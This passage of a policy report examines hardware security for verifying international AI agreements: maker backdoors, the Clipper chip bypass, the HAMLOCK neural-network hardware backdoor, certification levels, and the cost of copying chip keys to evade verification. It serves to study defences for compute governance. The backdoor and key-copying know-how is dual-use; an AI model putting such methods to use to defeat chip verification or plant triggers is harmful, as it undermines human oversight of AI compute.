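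The need for secrecy does not restrain a government that has decided to break the agreement openly. Petrie treats a state that openly unlocks its chips as a more ambitious case than a secret project. A copied key is of little use to that state, because the state no longer needs anyone to believe its reports. The other side would need a way to stop the chips from working.

### Hidden access left by the maker

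A government does not have to attack a chip if the manufacturer left a backdoor. For example, the manufacturer could keep a list of the secrets its factory writes into the fuses, which would reduce both F and c to almost nothing. If the manufacturer is under the control of the government that the agreement restricts, that government could forge any report. If the other side controls the manufacturer, the chips' owner has to worry about spying and sabotage.

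Ansari considers a back door added during design, manufacture or packaging a more serious threat from states than attacks on finished chips, because it affects an entire production run. Finished chips have to be attacked one at a time.

*Tamper Resistance* describes a precedent for hidden access, in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) paid the security company RSA $10 million to use a random number generator that seems to have contained an NSA trapdoor. If a chip generated its identity key with such a generator, the key would look random to everyone except the people who knew the trapdoor.

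The US government was open about the FBI's access to the Clipper chip, but it did not work reliably. The chip attached a field to each message that let the FBI recover the key, with a 16-bit check to stop users from substituting a false field. Matt Blaze showed that a user could get around this without opening the chip, by trying keys until one passed the check, which takes about 65,000 attempts on average.

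Extra circuits can be very hard to find. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes HAMLOCK, an attack that adds a few gates to an AI chip. Some check a few bits for a trigger, and others add a fixed number to the neural network's calculation. On a 45 nm process, the added gates took up at most about 0.1% of the chip. Power consumption rose by a few percent in one of the three designs tested and by less in the other two, which is within normal variation between chips. HAMLOCK does not leak keys, but a circuit that did might be just as small.

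*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors take apart a random sample of chips, photograph each layer and compare the result with a design that the maker has disclosed. They would then have to check that the design contains no back door. Security researchers have studied this second check less, because they more often assume that the factory is dishonest and the designer honest. Taking apart a modern chip is slow because it may have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could work on several chips at once and examine only the root of trust. An open-source root of trust would be easier to check, but inspectors would still have to confirm that it controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy.

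Even a perfect inspection of a chip cannot rule out that a company kept a copy of the chip's key. It might be better for each chip to generate its own key while inspectors from both governments watch, using a random source that those governments have examined.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. Taps on the network cables would record evidence, and small, simple devices would handle the security-critical steps. Guards and inspectors would make sure the equipment was installed correctly. The design may use signing keys, seals and PUFs, but never as the only protection. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post about this work, assumes the two sides are hostile states. A copied GPU key would do much less damage in such a system, but the states would have to admit inspectors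 and install new equipment.

### What certificates measure

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment, has four levels. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure that erases unprotected keys if someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires the equipment to detect penetration from any direction and to withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures. *Tamper Resistance* explains that IBM's engineers proposed six levels, but the original standard adopted only the lowest three and the highest. Experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack, so many of the better commercial products aimed for an unofficial "level 3.5".

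IBM divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. Its 4758 security module, the first commercial product to reach Level 4, the top level of the US standard FIPS 140-1, was meant to stop all three. These classes are now less distinct because outsiders can rent instruments that only funded organisations used to own.

Smartcard makers usually rely on Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme. Evaluators attack the card and score each successful attack on the time, skill, inside knowledge, sample chips and equipment it took. They score developing the attack and repeating it separately, then add the two scores. For the highest grade, every attack they find must score at least 31 points.

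The two scores correspond roughly to F and to the cost per key, but their total hides the difference between them. A chip that is very hard to attack the first time and easy afterwards can get the same total as a chip that is moderately hard to attack every time. The former would be better for protecting model weights, and the latter for location checks. The total also doesn't account for V, since a bank card and an AI accelerator both need 31 points.

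Certified products sometimes fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the case of a graduate student who used a laptop to break Intel's Trusted Platform Module, which stores a computer's keys and had a high security certification.

Little public information exists for AI accelerators. NVIDIA engineers have listed the cryptography in Hopper GPUs at FIPS 140-3 Level 2, but this may be a design goal rather than the result of a completed evaluation. A FIPS certificate names the exact module that the laboratory tested and rates its physical security separately, so a buyer should check that the certificate covers the processor handling the identity key. NVIDIA's threat model excludes the sophisticated physical attacks that the higher grades are supposed to cover. Caliptra's designers have prepared it for FIPS certification, but each vendor must still submit its own chip, because physical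 resistance depends on how the vendor builds it.

RAND's security levels grade how well a company protects its model weights overall. Lisa Thiergart explains in the 2025 talk *Security* that Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is for a company that is a priority target of a state. A developer who controls the building can use these levels as a guide, but a regulator can't use them to judge how well a GPU resists tampering by the company that owns it.

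*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets requirements for the top security level, SL5, starting with those that take years to plan, such as buildings and hardware purchases. Its part on security architecture calls for secure key storage in each accelerator and tamper protection around the cores and memory that hold unencrypted data. It says commercial accelerators still fall short of SL5.

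One of the standard's open questions is whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Another open question is whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is good enough for cryptographic protection or whether data centres need Type 1 equipment, which the NSA certifies for classified information. Level 3 would be a weak defence against a state that had the device in its own laboratory, but it is more reasonable inside a guarded building, where the attacker first has to reach the device.

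IAPS complained that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres, but several are now in development. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, devoted part of a July workshop to the SL5 work, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Disagreement over what is enough

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) bases the protection a chip needs on how hostile its owner is, and distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A company that would lose its supply of GPUs if caught has to hide its tampering, so chips that show evidence of tampering may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. CNAS suggests starting with firmware updates, then making chips tamper-evident, and later hardening them so that inspections matter less. It estimates that leading companies could achieve adequate hardware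 security in 18 months to four years.

This approach avoids waiting for a perfect chip, but an owner's behaviour can change after the sale. A government that hides its violations today might commit them openly in a war, and nobody could then strengthen the chips it already has. Tamper evidence also doesn't help against the theft of weights. CNAS has proposed a public prize for breaking the security features of today's AI chips, which would help settle how much protection they offer by replacing guesses about F and c with evidence.

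*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more pessimistic, calling the hardware security problems of on-chip verification severe and unsolved. One reason is that a company loses sales if it delays a GPU to improve its security. Another is that engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware, and replacing 4 million insecure GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Companies also spend little on finding such flaws early. Even those that pay outsiders to report them rarely offer more than $100,000 for a critical hardware vulnerability, while a thief could use the same flaw to steal a model worth $300 million.

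One expert interviewed for the paper said that researchers had broken every hardware security module they obtained, but *Tamper Resistance* says that the best modules withstand all known physical attacks. Both can be true if most of the breaks exploited software, as Anderson's own attack on the 4758 did. If so, a better enclosure would not have prevented them.

The paper acknowledges that existing features may turn out to be secure enough, and notes that iPhones have become much harder to break into since the early 2010s. It calls only for a secure boot process that nobody can disable unnoticed, supported by random inspections. The paper deals mainly with states that check on each other, so its pessimistic conclusions don't fully apply to smugglers, who have less money and have to make a profit.

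Ansari argues that for companies and other non-state groups, protection only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance, and for states it only has to make cheating detectable. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating at nuclear sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly says that inspections can often substitute for technology that is not ready.

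Ansari adds that editing or probing thousands of chips individually is economically implausible even for states. That is true only if each chip is expensive to attack. At $6,000 per key, including the cost of ruined GPUs, copying 10,000 keys would cost a fifth as much as the GPUs themselves. Ansari also accepts that well-funded groups outside government can carry out voltage glitching attacks with commercial tools. These attacks may be much cheaper to repeat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls for stronger protection, against well-resourced attackers that might include states.

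Short product lives strengthen the case for modest protection against smuggling. If the smuggler's profit per GPU falls by 30% a year as newer models appear, and the attack takes two years to develop, the gain from 10,000 GPUs drops from $150 million to about $74 million, barely more than the $70 million it costs to copy their keys. Short product lives help less if the next generation has a similar root of trust, because the smuggler can reuse most of the work.

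Pay-television companies also relied on delaying attackers. According to *Tamper Resistance*, they put several keys or algorithms in each card and used only some of them. When pirate cards appeared, the company broadcast a command that switched genuine cards to unused keys or algorithms, and the pirates' customers lost their channels until somebody repeated the attack. This stopped working once attackers learned to read a card's entire memory, including the unused keys. Caliptra's four slots of spare fuses avoid that weakness because they stay blank until someone needs them.
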